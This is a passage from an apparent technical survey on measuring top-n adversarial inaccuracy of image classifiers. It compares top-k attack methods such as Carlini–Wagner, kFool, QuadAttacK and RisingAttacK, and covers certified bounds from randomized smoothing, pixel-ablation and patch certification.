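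Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, checked where the true label ranked after several top-1 attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network. They used 1,000 validation images, two from each of 500 classes, that ResNet-50 and a second network had both classified correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack tried nine values of the constant that balances error against perturbation size, with either 30 or 1,000 steps for each value.

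| Attack | Top-1 success | True label still in top 3 | Still in top 5 | Still in top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 30 steps | 99.9% | 36.9% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 20.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 100% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 2.6 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 12% | 306.5 |
| PGD with momentum, 10 steps | 99.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 404.4 |

The longer Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image for n = 1, yet a tester who counted its top-5 errors would find only 13%. (The average rank of 2.6 fits the other columns only if the first place counts as rank 0. In ordinary counting it would be about 3.6.)

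PGD's much higher ranks come partly from much larger perturbations. Its ℓ∞ limit was 16/255, and its ℓ2 sizes were around 14, against about 0.5 for the longer Carlini–Wagner attack. The two Carlini–Wagner rows give a more informative comparison. With random target labels, the extra steps cut the average ℓ2 size, which the attack is designed to minimize, from 1.27 to 0.52, but they also left far more true labels in the top five.

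The loss explains why. For a chosen wrong label t, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation's size plus a multiple of

max(0, max over c ≠ t of z_c, minus z_t)

Suppose the true label scores 8 and the next five labels score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The attack lowers the true label to 7 and raises one of the others to 7.1. The loss is now zero, so raising the other four would not reduce it further. The attack can only reduce the size term, which moves the image back towards the original until the raised label barely leads.

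DeepFool has the same problem because it stops when the top label changes. Tursynbek and colleagues found that on MNIST, DeepFool left the original label in second place on every image, and on CIFAR-10 it never pushed the original label out of the top five. An attack built for one value of n may not work for a larger n. Their attack, set to n = 3, removed the original label from the top three on 99.9% of MNIST images but from the top five on only 9.4%. Set to n = 5, it removed the label from the top five on 99.8%.

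### Three goals that share a name

Papers use "top-k attack" for at least three different goals:

- **Removing the true label.** The true label must leave the top n, and it doesn't matter which labels replace it.
- **Replacing the whole list.** None of the n labels that ranked highest on the clean image may stay in the top n.
- **Dictating the list.** The attacker names n wrong labels, and they must fill the top n in a given order.

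Suppose a classifier ranks the labels for a clean image in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, where A is the true label and n = 3. An attacker who wants to dictate the top three labels has chosen D, E, F.

| Top three after the attack | True label removed | Whole list replaced | List dictated |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | Yes | No | No |
| E, D, F | Yes | Yes | No |
| D, E, F | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first goal, removing the true label from the top n, matches the definition of top-n inaccuracy. An attack that dictates the list also removes the true label, provided that label isn't among the chosen ones, because the chosen labels fill all n places. Replacing the whole list also removes the true label, unless it was already outside the top n, in which case the classifier had already made a top-n error on the clean image.

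When an attack fails to produce a chosen list, the true label may still be easy to push out of the top n. For example, an attack may fail to produce D, E, F at a perturbation size where B, C, D is easy to reach. Such failures are therefore weak evidence about top-n inaccuracy. The smallest perturbation that produces a chosen list without the true label is at least as large as the smallest one that pushes the true label out of the top n, and often much larger.

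*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a black-box attack on ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 4 and 30,000 queries. The attack removed the true label from the top four on 99.4% of images, but succeeded on 55.7% when it had to fill the top four with a chosen set of labels, in any order. The chosen sets came from the network's top four predictions for other photographs.

A paper's formulas may not make the attack's goal clear. Reza and colleagues also attack classifiers that assign several labels to one picture. Their written success condition requires only that at least one of the original labels has left the top K, but the quantity that guides their attack turns positive only when all of them have left. The two conditions are the same when there is only one true label.

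### A margin against the n-th rival

The simplest change to a top-1 attack is to replace its loss. Let r₍ₙ₎(x) now be the n-th highest score among all labels except the true one. The top-n margin is

mₙ(x) = r₍ₙ₎(x) − z_y(x)

If mₙ is positive, at least n wrong labels outscore the true label, so the true label is outside the top n. If mₙ is negative, the true label is still in the top n. When n = 1, mₙ is the ordinary margin loss.

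Suppose the true label scores 5 and its rivals 4, 3 and 1. The margins are −1 for n = 1, −2 for n = 2 and −4 for n = 3. A perturbation then changes the true label's score to 4.5 and the rivals' to 5, 4.7 and 2. The margins are now 0.5, 0.2 and −2.5, so the image is a top-1 and top-2 error but not a top-3 error.

PGD, Auto-PGD and most other gradient attacks can use this loss without further changes. One weakness is that its gradient depends on only two scores, the true label's and the n-th rival's. When another label becomes the n-th rival, the search direction changes abruptly, and a step that raises one rival's score can lower the score of another that had already passed the true label. Restarts and smaller steps therefore probably matter more than for n = 1.

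Reza and colleagues use this margin, computed from probabilities, in an attack that sees only the classifier's outputs. Their method estimates a gradient by adding many random low-frequency patterns to the image and weighting each pattern by the margin it produces. It follows that gradient until the true label leaves the top n, then repeatedly searches along a semicircle for a closer point on the boundary. They also gave Square Attack a top-n margin so that they could compare the two. Each attack had 30,000 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. These are the success rates, with Square Attack first and the new method second:

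| n | ℓ2 size 1 | ℓ2 size 2 | ℓ2 size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% / 87.9% | 96.3% / 99.3% | 99.8% / 100% |
| 2 | 55.4% / 74.8% | 85.0% / 97.2% | 98.9% / 100% |
| 3 | 44.5% / 67.8% | 72.3% / 93.9% | 97.4% / 99.6% |
| 4 | 30.0% / 61.3% | 66.8% / 92.6% | 95.1% / 99.4% |

At perturbation size 1, raising n from 1 to 4 lowers Square Attack's success rate by 46 points but the newer attack's by only 27. Testing with a weak attack therefore overstates how much a larger n protects the classifier, even when the attack uses the right loss for the task.

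### Why these success rates are not inaccuracies

A tester can convert a top-1 success rate to top-1 inaccuracy by adding back the clean errors. This doesn't work for larger n if the tester attacks only images whose true label ranks first, because that leaves out images whose true label ranks second through n-th. Those images count as correct under top-n and are probably among the easiest to turn into errors.

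Let c₁ and cₙ be the clean top-1 and top-n inaccuracies, and let s be the share of images with the true label in first place on which the attack pushes it out of the top n. The share of all images that count as errors under this attack must lie between

cₙ + (1 − c₁) · s and c₁ + (1 − c₁) · s

With clean inaccuracies of 22.5% for top-1 and 5.7% for top-5, an attack success rate of 50% could mean a top-5 inaccuracy anywhere from 44.5% to 61.3%. The lower figure assumes that the attack would fail on every omitted image, and the upper figure assumes that it would succeed on all of them. The tester can avoid this 17-point range by attacking every image whose true label is in the top n.

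### Moving towards several boundaries at once

Tursynbek and colleagues extended DeepFool to larger n. Their attack, kFool, estimates the straight-line distance rᵢ to the boundary with each of the n nearest rivals and the direction uᵢ of the shortest step to it, scaled to length 1. Under an ℓ2 norm, it adds the directions together and takes the step

δ = (Σ rᵢ / ‖Σ uᵢ‖₂²) · Σ uᵢ

It then recomputes the gradients and repeats the step until the original label leaves the top n. For two rival labels, the summed direction bisects the angle between the two individual directions, so a small step brings the image closer to both boundaries. DeepFool, by contrast, steps towards one boundary and can move the image away from the other.

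The bisecting direction usually isn't the shortest route. In the earlier example, with rivals at distances 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, the first kFool step moves the image 3.5 towards each, which passes the nearer rival but not the farther one. Continuing in the same direction until the image has passed both gives a perturbation of size 5.7, compared with the minimum of 5.

kFool's main advantage is speed. On ImageNet with n = 5, it took 0.68 seconds per image and succeeded on 99.8% of images. A top-n version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 99.9% and found perturbations about half as large, but took 33.3 seconds per image. kFool therefore suits a quick first pass over the validation set better than a final measurement. Tursynbek and colleagues ran kFool on ImageNet networks trained to resist top-1 attacks and found that this training also made them harder to attack for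 n = 5.

kFool can be used to build a single perturbation that pushes the original label out of the top n for many images. The procedure starts with a perturbation v set to zero and goes through a set of training images. If an image's original label is still in the top n after adding v, kFool finds a further change that pushes it out. The procedure adds that change to v and trims the result to the size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v works on enough images.

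The perturbation v was built from 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 40,000, with n = 3 and an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255. The table also includes an older method that uses DeepFool to build a shared perturbation.

| Network | Original label out of top 3, DeepFool version | Original label out of top 3, kFool version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| VGG-16 | 68.8% | 73.2% |
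| MobileNetV2 | 80.3% | 85.5% |

The older version does nearly as well here, although DeepFool on individual images never pushed the label out of even the top two on MNIST. A likely reason is that a shared perturbation uses most of its size limit and isn't scaled down for each image, so it often goes far past the nearest boundary.

An attacker who prepares such a perturbation in advance doesn't need to see the image or run a search on it. Top-n inaccuracy assumes a less restricted attacker, who can use a different perturbation for every image, so these rates would understate it. The perturbations worked less well on networks other than the ones they were made for. The one made for VGG-16 removed the original label from ResNet-18's top three on 34.5% of images, and the one made for MobileNetV2 removed it from VGG-16's top three on 15.0%.

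### Dictating the whole list

The first attacks to fill the top n with chosen labels in a chosen order came from Zhang and Wu. They began by extending the Carlini–Wagner loss to a list of targets t₁, …, tₙ:

Σᵢ max(0, max over j ∉ {t₁, …, tᵢ} of z_j, minus z_tᵢ)

The sum reaches zero when each target scores at least as high as every label that should come after it. The second method, adversarial distillation, specifies the complete output the attacker wants and then searches for an image that produces it. The targets get scores of 10, 9.7, 9.4 and so on, and all other labels get about 1 or less, with slightly more for labels whose names are close in meaning to the targets. For five targets, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of roughly 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%. The attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from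 the desired ones, together with the perturbation's size.

With 9 × 30 steps and five random targets, the extended Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 29.3% of the ResNet-50 images and the distillation attack on 80.7%. With 9 × 1,000 steps, both succeeded on 100%, with average ℓ2 perturbation sizes of 2.16 and 1.35, respectively. The smaller step budget therefore made the network appear more resistant than it was.

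The size of the perturbation also depends on which labels the attack targets. When Zhang and Wu targeted the five labels with the highest scores on the clean image, distillation needed an average ℓ2 size of 0.65. The five lowest-scoring labels needed 1.47. A tester using this kind of attack to estimate top-n inaccuracy should therefore target the highest-ranked wrong labels, since random targets double the perturbation size and the error counts the same either way.

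### QuadAttacK

Both of Zhang and Wu's losses can disturb an order that is already partly right. In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) give an example with five classes and the target list 2, 3, 1. If the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1, the three targets are in the correct relative order, and only classes 4 and 5 need to move below them. The Carlini–Wagner version they consider pulls up all three targets without regard to that order, so the next ranking could be 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.

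Their attack states the order directly as a set of inequalities:

z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄ and z₁ > z₅

The inequalities are hard to satisfy by changing pixels, because the scores depend on the pixels in a complicated way. But the network's last layer is linear, and computes each score as a weighted sum of features from earlier layers. QuadAttacK first finds the feature values that satisfy every inequality with the least change from the current ones. This is a quadratic programme, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear conditions, and standard software solves it exactly. The attack then takes a gradient step on the image to bring its features closer to that solution, while penalising the size of the perturbation, and repeats both steps.

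The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that four networks had all classified correctly, with five random target lists per image. For n = 10 on ResNet-50, the attack had an average success rate of 99.8% with 60 steps, compared with 10.0% for distillation, and its perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 5.1. Trying nine settings of the balance between success and size, with 60 steps each, gave a success rate of 99.9% and reduced the average size to 1.9. A single run can therefore produce perturbations far larger than the minimum, even when the attack nearly always succeeds.

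### RisingAttacK

QuadAttacK looks for the closest solution among features, which may not correspond to the closest image. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, solve the quadratic programme for the pixels themselves. Their attack, RisingAttacK, repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each relevant score with respect to every pixel value. Together, these gradients form a matrix called the Jacobian, which predicts how the scores will respond to a small perturbation.
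2. Use the Jacobian to turn the required order of labels into linear inequalities, Aδ ≤ c. To keep the problem small, use only about six times as many scores as there are targets.
3. Split A into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and the numbers in Σ measure how strongly a step in each direction affects the inequalities.
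4. Find the smallest suitable combination of those directions, and update the image.

For ten targets and a photograph with 150,528 numbers, step 4 has about 60 unknowns. Ignoring the other directions doesn't make the solution worse, because moving along them doesn't affect any of the linear inequalities and only makes the perturbation larger.

The paper simplifies the inequalities again by multiplying both sides by the transpose of U. This step isn't valid in general, because U can contain negative numbers, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The simplified problem may therefore have a different solution from the original. The successful attacks are still valid, since anyone can check them by classifying the perturbed images, but the perturbations may not be minimal.

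The attack also has to deal with the error in the straight-line prediction. Until it finds an image with the right ranking, it looks for the solution closest to the current image, and afterwards for the one closest to the original. It also trims the largest 0.5% of pixel changes in each solution. These are the average results on ResNet-50 with 60 steps and random targets:

| n | QuadAttacK, success | QuadAttacK, ℓ2 size | RisingAttacK, success | RisingAttacK, ℓ2 size |
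|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 1.44 | 99.92% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 4.00 | 95.6% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 6.52 | 99.4% | 2.08 |
| 20 | 83.4% | 10.09 | 83.1% | 3.75 |
| 30 | 20.8% | 11.81 | 66.4% | 7.03 |

RisingAttacK's perturbations are much smaller, although the averages cover only successful attacks and so may come from different images. The published table appears to have its ℓ1 and ℓ2 headings swapped. For n = 20, QuadAttacK's success rate is 83.4% in this table but was 25.5% in its original paper, also on ResNet-50 with 60 steps. The two papers took their trained networks from different software libraries, which may explain the gap, so the name "ResNet-50" alone doesn't identify which network was tested.

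The results show that, for most of the 1,000 selected images, some perturbation puts the true label below 20 or even 30 others, but these percentages are not top-n inaccuracies on the validation set. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers had all classified the selected images correctly, so the sample excludes every clean error. The success rates were also measured without a fixed perturbation limit, and the attacker had to produce a full list of random labels in order.

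The results for ViT-B, one of the transformers, show that an attack can fail even when the model is vulnerable. RisingAttacK succeeded on 99.4% of attempts for n = 10 but only 57.1% for n = 5. Any image with ten random targets in the right order also has the first five in the right order. Almost all of the five-label problems must therefore have had a solution, but RisingAttacK missed more than 40% of them, while QuadAttacK solved 99.8% of the five-label problems.

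### The rank of the true label as a measure

A tester can record the true label's rank after the attack instead of whether it has left the top n. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) calls this the interest class rank. If the true label falls to 20th place, the image is a top-n error only when n is 19 or less, so the rank gives the result for every n.

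Top-n inaccuracy can't be calculated from the average rank of the true labels, so the tester needs to keep the individual ranks. Suppose that attacks leave the true labels of two images in 2nd and 1,000th place, and the true labels of two other images both in 501st. The average rank is 501 for both pairs, but the top-5 inaccuracy is 50% for the first pair and 100% for the second.

Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and 20 steps. Three losses all reached 100% success for n = 1, yet left the true label at very different average ranks: 391 with the margin loss, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000, the last possible place, with a new loss called relative cross-entropy. The new loss subtracts the average cross-entropy over all labels from the true label's cross-entropy. The logarithms cancel, leaving a simple formula:

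(average of all the scores) − z_y

A three-class example from the paper shows how the losses differ. The true label scores 1 and the others 0.2 and −1.2. The gradients with respect to the three scores are:

| Loss | True label | Nearer rival | Farther rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Among the rival classes, the margin loss raises only the nearest one's score, and cross-entropy mostly raises that same score. Relative cross-entropy raises every rival's score equally, regardless of where the image currently lies.

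The true label's average rank of 391 under the margin loss is far higher than the 2.6 that Zhang and Wu found for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also compares two scores. The images, versions of the loss and perturbation sizes differ, but the contrast suggests that shrinking the perturbation matters more than the choice of scores in keeping the true label near the top. An attack that uses its full limit can push the label far down the ranking by accident. This is less likely at small ε, where the curves for different n are farthest apart.

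Zhang and colleagues also studied transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it on another. They took perturbations made on ResNet-50 and tested them on two other networks:

| Loss | DenseNet-121, top-1 errors | DenseNet-121, average rank | ResNet-152, top-1 errors | ResNet-152, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 76.5% | 15 | 85.6% | 24 |
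| Cross-entropy | 75.4% | 34 | 85.2% | 61 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 75.8% | 72 | 85.6% | 145 |

The three losses caused similar top-1 error rates, but relative cross-entropy pushed the true label about five or six times as far down the ranking as the margin loss did. Attacks that pushed the true label further down on ResNet-50 generally did so on the other networks as well. This is evidence against a common belief that attacks fitted closely to one network transfer badly. With enough steps, the iterative attack also transferred better than FGSM, contrary to what researchers had thought.

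Relative cross-entropy isn't the best choice for every n. When Zhang and colleagues transferred attacks between two CIFAR-10 networks, it gave the true label an average rank of 8.2, compared with 6.0 for the margin loss, but lowered top-1 success from 99.7% to 99.1%. It also made slower progress in the first few steps. To cause a top-5 error with a small perturbation, an attack needs to raise five other classes above the true label. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, effort spent on the other 994 may be wasted.

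### A procedure for several values of n

The safest approach is to run a separate attack for each n and then pool everything that the attacks find:

1. Choose the values of n, and record the true label's rank on every clean image. An image with the true label outside the top n gets a distance of 0 for that n.
2. For each n, attack every remaining image with the top-n margin loss. Let the attack stop, or start shrinking the perturbation, only after the true label has left the top n.
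3. Add at least one attack with a different loss, such as relative cross-entropy or an ordered attack aimed at the n highest-ranked wrong labels.
4. After each step of each attack, record the perturbation's norm and the true label's rank, if the perturbed image is valid. The attack usually computes the scores anyway, so this takes few extra passes.
5. For each image and each n, find the smallest recorded perturbation that leaves the true label ranked below n-th place. Its norm is the measured distance dₙ.
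6. Calculate each curve by counting the distances that do not exceed ε, as for top-1.

Suppose four attacks on one image produce these perturbations:

| Attack | ℓ∞ size | Rank of the true label | Counts as an error for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 margin | 2/255 | 2 | n = 1 |
| Top-3 margin | 5/255 | 4 | n = 1 to 3 |
| Top-5 margin | 8/255 | 6 | n = 1 to 5 |
| Ordered, five nearest rivals | 7/255 | 9 | n = 1 to 8 |

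The measured distances are 2/255 for n = 1, 5/255 for n = 3 and 7/255 for n = 5. The ordered attack had a harder task than the attack designed for n = 5, but still improved on it. A tester who ran only the top-1 attack would have found no top-3 or top-5 errors. Running only the top-5 attack would have made the measured top-1 distance four times too large.

For fixed-budget attacks, the tester can pool results in the same way at each ε and count an error found at one ε as an error at every larger ε. Pooling also ensures that the measured curve for a larger n never rises above the curve for a smaller n. The tester should also keep each attack's separate results. If the top-5 attack often finds smaller top-1 perturbations than the top-1 attack does, the top-1 attack needs more steps or a different loss.

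## Guaranteed limits on inaccuracy

Attacks give only a lower bound on inaccuracy, however many the tester pools, and proofs supply the upper bound. Suppose a proof shows that no perturbation smaller than R can push an image's true label out of the top n. R is then the image's certified radius, and the image can't be an error at any ε below R. If Rᵢ is the certified radius of image i, or 0 where the proof fails, then

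Iₙ(ε) ≤ (1/N) · |{ i : Rᵢ ≤ ε }|

The upper bound on inaccuracy at perturbation size ε uses the formula for minimum-norm attacks, with certified radii in place of the measured distances. Papers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of images whose radius is at least ε. Subtracting that share from one gives the upper bound.

Some proofs, such as those of Tjeng and colleagues and Chiu and colleagues, analyse the network itself. As of 2019, no proof of this kind had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing was the method that did work on ImageNet, and it avoids the difficulty by changing the classifier.

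### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any network, which they call the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier from it. The smoothed classifier ranks labels by how often the base classifier chooses them when the image has random noise added. To certify one image:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and classify the noisy copy with the base classifier. Repeat this many times, typically 100,000.
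2. Count how many copies receive each label.
3. Turn the counts into a lower bound on the true label's probability and upper bounds on its rivals' probabilities.
4. From these bounds, compute the radius within which the true label must stay in the top n.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still get the same image wrong after a tiny perturbation, so a tester can't use smoothing to bound the inaccuracy curve of an ordinary network already in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, also distinguishes proofs about a network from those about an averaged classifier.

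The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of about 0.5 × √(224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 194, while the certified radii are around 0.5. A network trained without such noise would classify the noisy copies badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images. Even so, the clean inaccuracy of their smoothed ImageNet classifiers rose with the noise, from 33% at σ = 0.25 to 43% at σ = 0.5 and 56% at σ = 1.

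### The top-1 radius

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies given each label can't change much.

The worst case has a simple shape. A label loses the most when the base classifier assigns it to everything on one side of a flat boundary and δ moves the cloud straight towards the other side. If the label's probability was p, it falls to

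Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. By the same reasoning, a rival with probability q can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The top-1 radius is the size at which these two values meet:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Suppose σ is 0.5, the true label has probability 0.6, and its two strongest rivals have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842, the radius is 0.25 × 1.095, or about 0.27. At that distance, the true label's probability could fall to 0.38 and the stronger rival's could rise to the same value.

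The formula holds for any base classifier, whatever its design. It is also tight, because some base classifier with the same two probabilities fails just beyond R. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

### The top-n radius

The true label leaves the top 2 only if both rivals overtake it. Putting the weaker rival's 0.1 into the same formula gives a simple top-2 radius of 0.384, but this assumes the weaker rival can gain as much as possible regardless of the stronger one. Both gain most from the same noisy copies, those farthest in the direction of δ, and each copy receives only one label, so they cannot both gain the maximum.

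Jia and colleagues therefore bound the rivals' combined probability. If two rivals together have at most 60%, the weaker has at most 30%, because the smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average. The same holds for any group chosen from the n strongest rivals. Let sₜ be the sum of the t smallest probabilities among those n rivals. The certified radius R solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, n of Φ(Φ⁻¹(sₜ) + R/σ) / t

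For n = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. For larger n, R has no simple expression, but a computer can find it by binary search.

In the example, s₁ is 0.1 and s₂ is 0.3. The combined bound, with t = 2, gives a radius of 0.389, slightly larger than the 0.384 from t = 1. At 0.389, at least 30.0% of the noisy copies get the true label and at most 60.0% get one of the two rivals, so the weaker rival has at most 30.0%. Without the combined bound, the limit on the weaker rival would be 30.7%, and the proof would fail at this radius. The top-2 radius is about 0.39 and the top-1 radius about 0.27, so at ε = 0.3 this image is certified for n = 2 but not for n = 1.

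### What sampling adds

A tester can only estimate the probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives 60,000 of 100,000 noisy copies the true label and 20,000 the strongest rival label. Jia and colleagues allow a total failure chance of α = 0.001 per image and divide it equally among the labels, so all the bounds hold together with 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 labels, the true label's probability is then at least about 59.3% and the rival's at most about 20.6%. Using these bounds instead of 60% and 20% shrinks the top-1 radius from 0.27 to 0.26.

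Cohen and colleagues used a simpler rule, which bounds only the true label's probability p and assumes that one other label could have all the remaining probability. In the example, this cuts the radius to about 0.12. The rule certifies nothing when p is below 0.5, even if no other label has more than 5%. It works better when p is close to 1, because it doesn't divide α among 1,000 labels.

Sampling also limits how large a radius can be. Under the simpler rule, if all 100,000 copies receive the true label, the tester can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Even a classifier that gave every image the same label would not get a larger radius, although no perturbation could change its answer. Plots of certified accuracy therefore drop suddenly to zero at some ε, where the upper bound on inaccuracy jumps to 100%. This jump results from the limited number of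 samples and doesn't show that the classifier fails at that size.

The deployed classifier must also sample, and it may abstain when two labels have similar counts. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions more frequent, even within the certified radius, by making the counts for two labels nearly equal. If a tester counts abstentions as errors, the certified bound no longer holds for the deployed classifier.

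### Certified results on ImageNet

Jia and colleagues applied their method to smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. These are the results at an ℓ2 size of 0.5:

| | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 46.6% | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| Upper bound on inaccuracy | 53.4% | 42.2% | 37.2% |

Each image's certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of sampling, so a claim about all the images together has to allow for a few wrong certificates. The percentages are all multiples of 0.2, so the test probably used 500 images, as Cohen and colleagues did. If so, the correction in the paper's appendix raises each bound by about one percentage point, and top-1 inaccuracy is at most 54.4% with 99.9% confidence. An estimate of inaccuracy on new photographs also has the usual sampling margin, about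 ±4.4 points for n = 1.

An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5 is small for an image of 150,528 numbers. Spread evenly, it changes each number by about a third of one brightness step. The certificate therefore rules out successful ℓ∞ attacks up to about 0.33/255, but gives no guarantee at the usual 4/255.

Certifying accuracy at larger perturbation sizes requires more noise. The best certified top-1 accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report are 49% at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 37% at 1 (σ = 0.5) and 12% at 3 (σ = 1). Each σ gives a different classifier, so an inaccuracy curve should keep σ fixed; a line through these three points would not describe any single classifier.

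Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that rate, 500 photographs would take 15 hours and the full validation set about 64 days on the same hardware. However, the same set of counts can be used for every ε and every n.

### Work since 2019

The 2019 radius is already tight, so later researchers could enlarge it only with better base classifiers or more information about them. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, but it gives the same top-1 formula and calls the approach behind it the best-performing kind of smoothing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes for full certificates that need less computation.

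Different kinds of noise protect against different kinds of perturbation, so other work has extended smoothing to new threat models. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine continuous parts, such as images, with discrete parts, such as text. For top-n inaccuracy, certificates exist against attacks that change a few pixels and against attacks that cover part of the image.

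### A few changed pixels

An attacker with an ℓ0 limit may change r pixels in any way. Gaussian noise is poorly suited to this, because five completely changed colour pixels can have an ℓ2 size of √15, or about 3.9. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead hides most of the picture. Each copy keeps e randomly chosen pixels and replaces the others with a fixed value. The smoothed classifier again ranks labels by how many copies receive them.

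A changed pixel matters only if a copy happens to keep it. With d pixels in the image, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the r changed pixels is

q = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels. If each copy keeps 1,000 and the attacker changes five, q is 9.6%. The true label can lose at most that share of the copies, and all its rivals together can gain at most that share. The true label stays in the top n if

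p − q > min over t = 1, …, n of (sₜ + q) / t

With the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.6 against 0.2 and 0.1, the condition for n = 1 is q < 0.2, which holds for up to 11 changed pixels. For n = 2, the t = 2 term gives q < 0.3, which holds for up to 17. Bounding only the class with probability 0.1 would certify 14. For n above 1, nobody can improve the general guarantee by more than one pixel without knowing more about the base classifier.

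With five changed pixels, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 60.8% for n = 1 and 69.2% for n = 3, using 100,000 copies of each photograph and 99.9% confidence per image. The inaccuracies are therefore at most 39.2% and 30.8%. For n = 3, the bound rises by only 4.8 percentage points between one changed pixel and five. Converting the ℓ2 certificate for Gaussian noise to the same threat model gives a top-3 inaccuracy bound of 91.0%. The two methods use different smoothed classifiers, so this comparison covers the classifiers as well as the proofs.

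### Patches

A patch attacker can change everything inside one region of the image, for example by putting a sticker on a product. For these attacks, the horizontal axis of the inaccuracy curve shows patch size. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *CostCert*, which certifies top-n predictions against a single square patch anywhere in the image.

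The classifier divides the image into overlapping vertical strips 19 pixels wide, one for each of 224 positions. A network labels each strip separately, each label counts as one vote, and the classifier ranks the classes by their vote totals. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 50 strips, so the attacker controls at most 50 votes.

For each possible patch position, *CostCert* discards the votes of the strips the patch touches and counts the rest. It then computes how many extra votes n other labels would need in total to tie with the true label. If this total exceeds the most votes the attacker can add at every position, the true label is guaranteed to stay in the top n.

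Zhou and colleagues give an example with 17 votes, nine for "panda" and four each for "dog" and "cat", in which the patch controls three of the panda votes. Without those, "panda" has six votes. The attacker would need four votes to bring both rivals level but has only three, so "panda" stays in the top 2. Older proofs compared labels in pairs and so counted the same three votes twice, once for "dog" and once for "cat". Each rival then reached seven votes, and the proofs could guarantee only third place. The sums of probabilities prevent the same mistake in smoothing.

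The next table gives upper bounds on inaccuracy for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both proofs apply to the same classifier, a vision transformer that classifies strips of an image separately and combines the results by vote.

| Patch area | n = 1, either proof | n = 5, pairwise proof | n = 5, *CostCert* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch (clean inaccuracy) | 29.7% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 53.9% | 41.5% | 30.4% |
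| 2% | 59.0% | 47.9% | 33.6% |
| 3% | 63.0% | 52.8% | 36.0% |

For n = 1, an attacker needs to raise only one rival class above the true one, so the proofs give the same bound. PatchGuard, an older defence that also masks suspicious areas, has a slightly better top-1 bound of 60.0% for patches covering 3% of the image, but its clean inaccuracy is higher.

These bounds involve no sampling, because the classifier counts the votes from all 224 strips. Collecting the votes takes 224 forward passes per image, compared with 100,000 for Gaussian smoothing. Analyzing the whole validation set took 1,048 seconds, apparently not counting the time to collect the votes.

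### Putting an attack and a proof together

For any one image, the certified radius can't exceed the true minimum distance, which can't exceed the distance an attack finds. The true inaccuracy curve therefore lies between the attack's curve and the proof's. Take the ten images from the top-1 example again, and suppose that a proof and an imperfect attack give these values, in units of 1/255:

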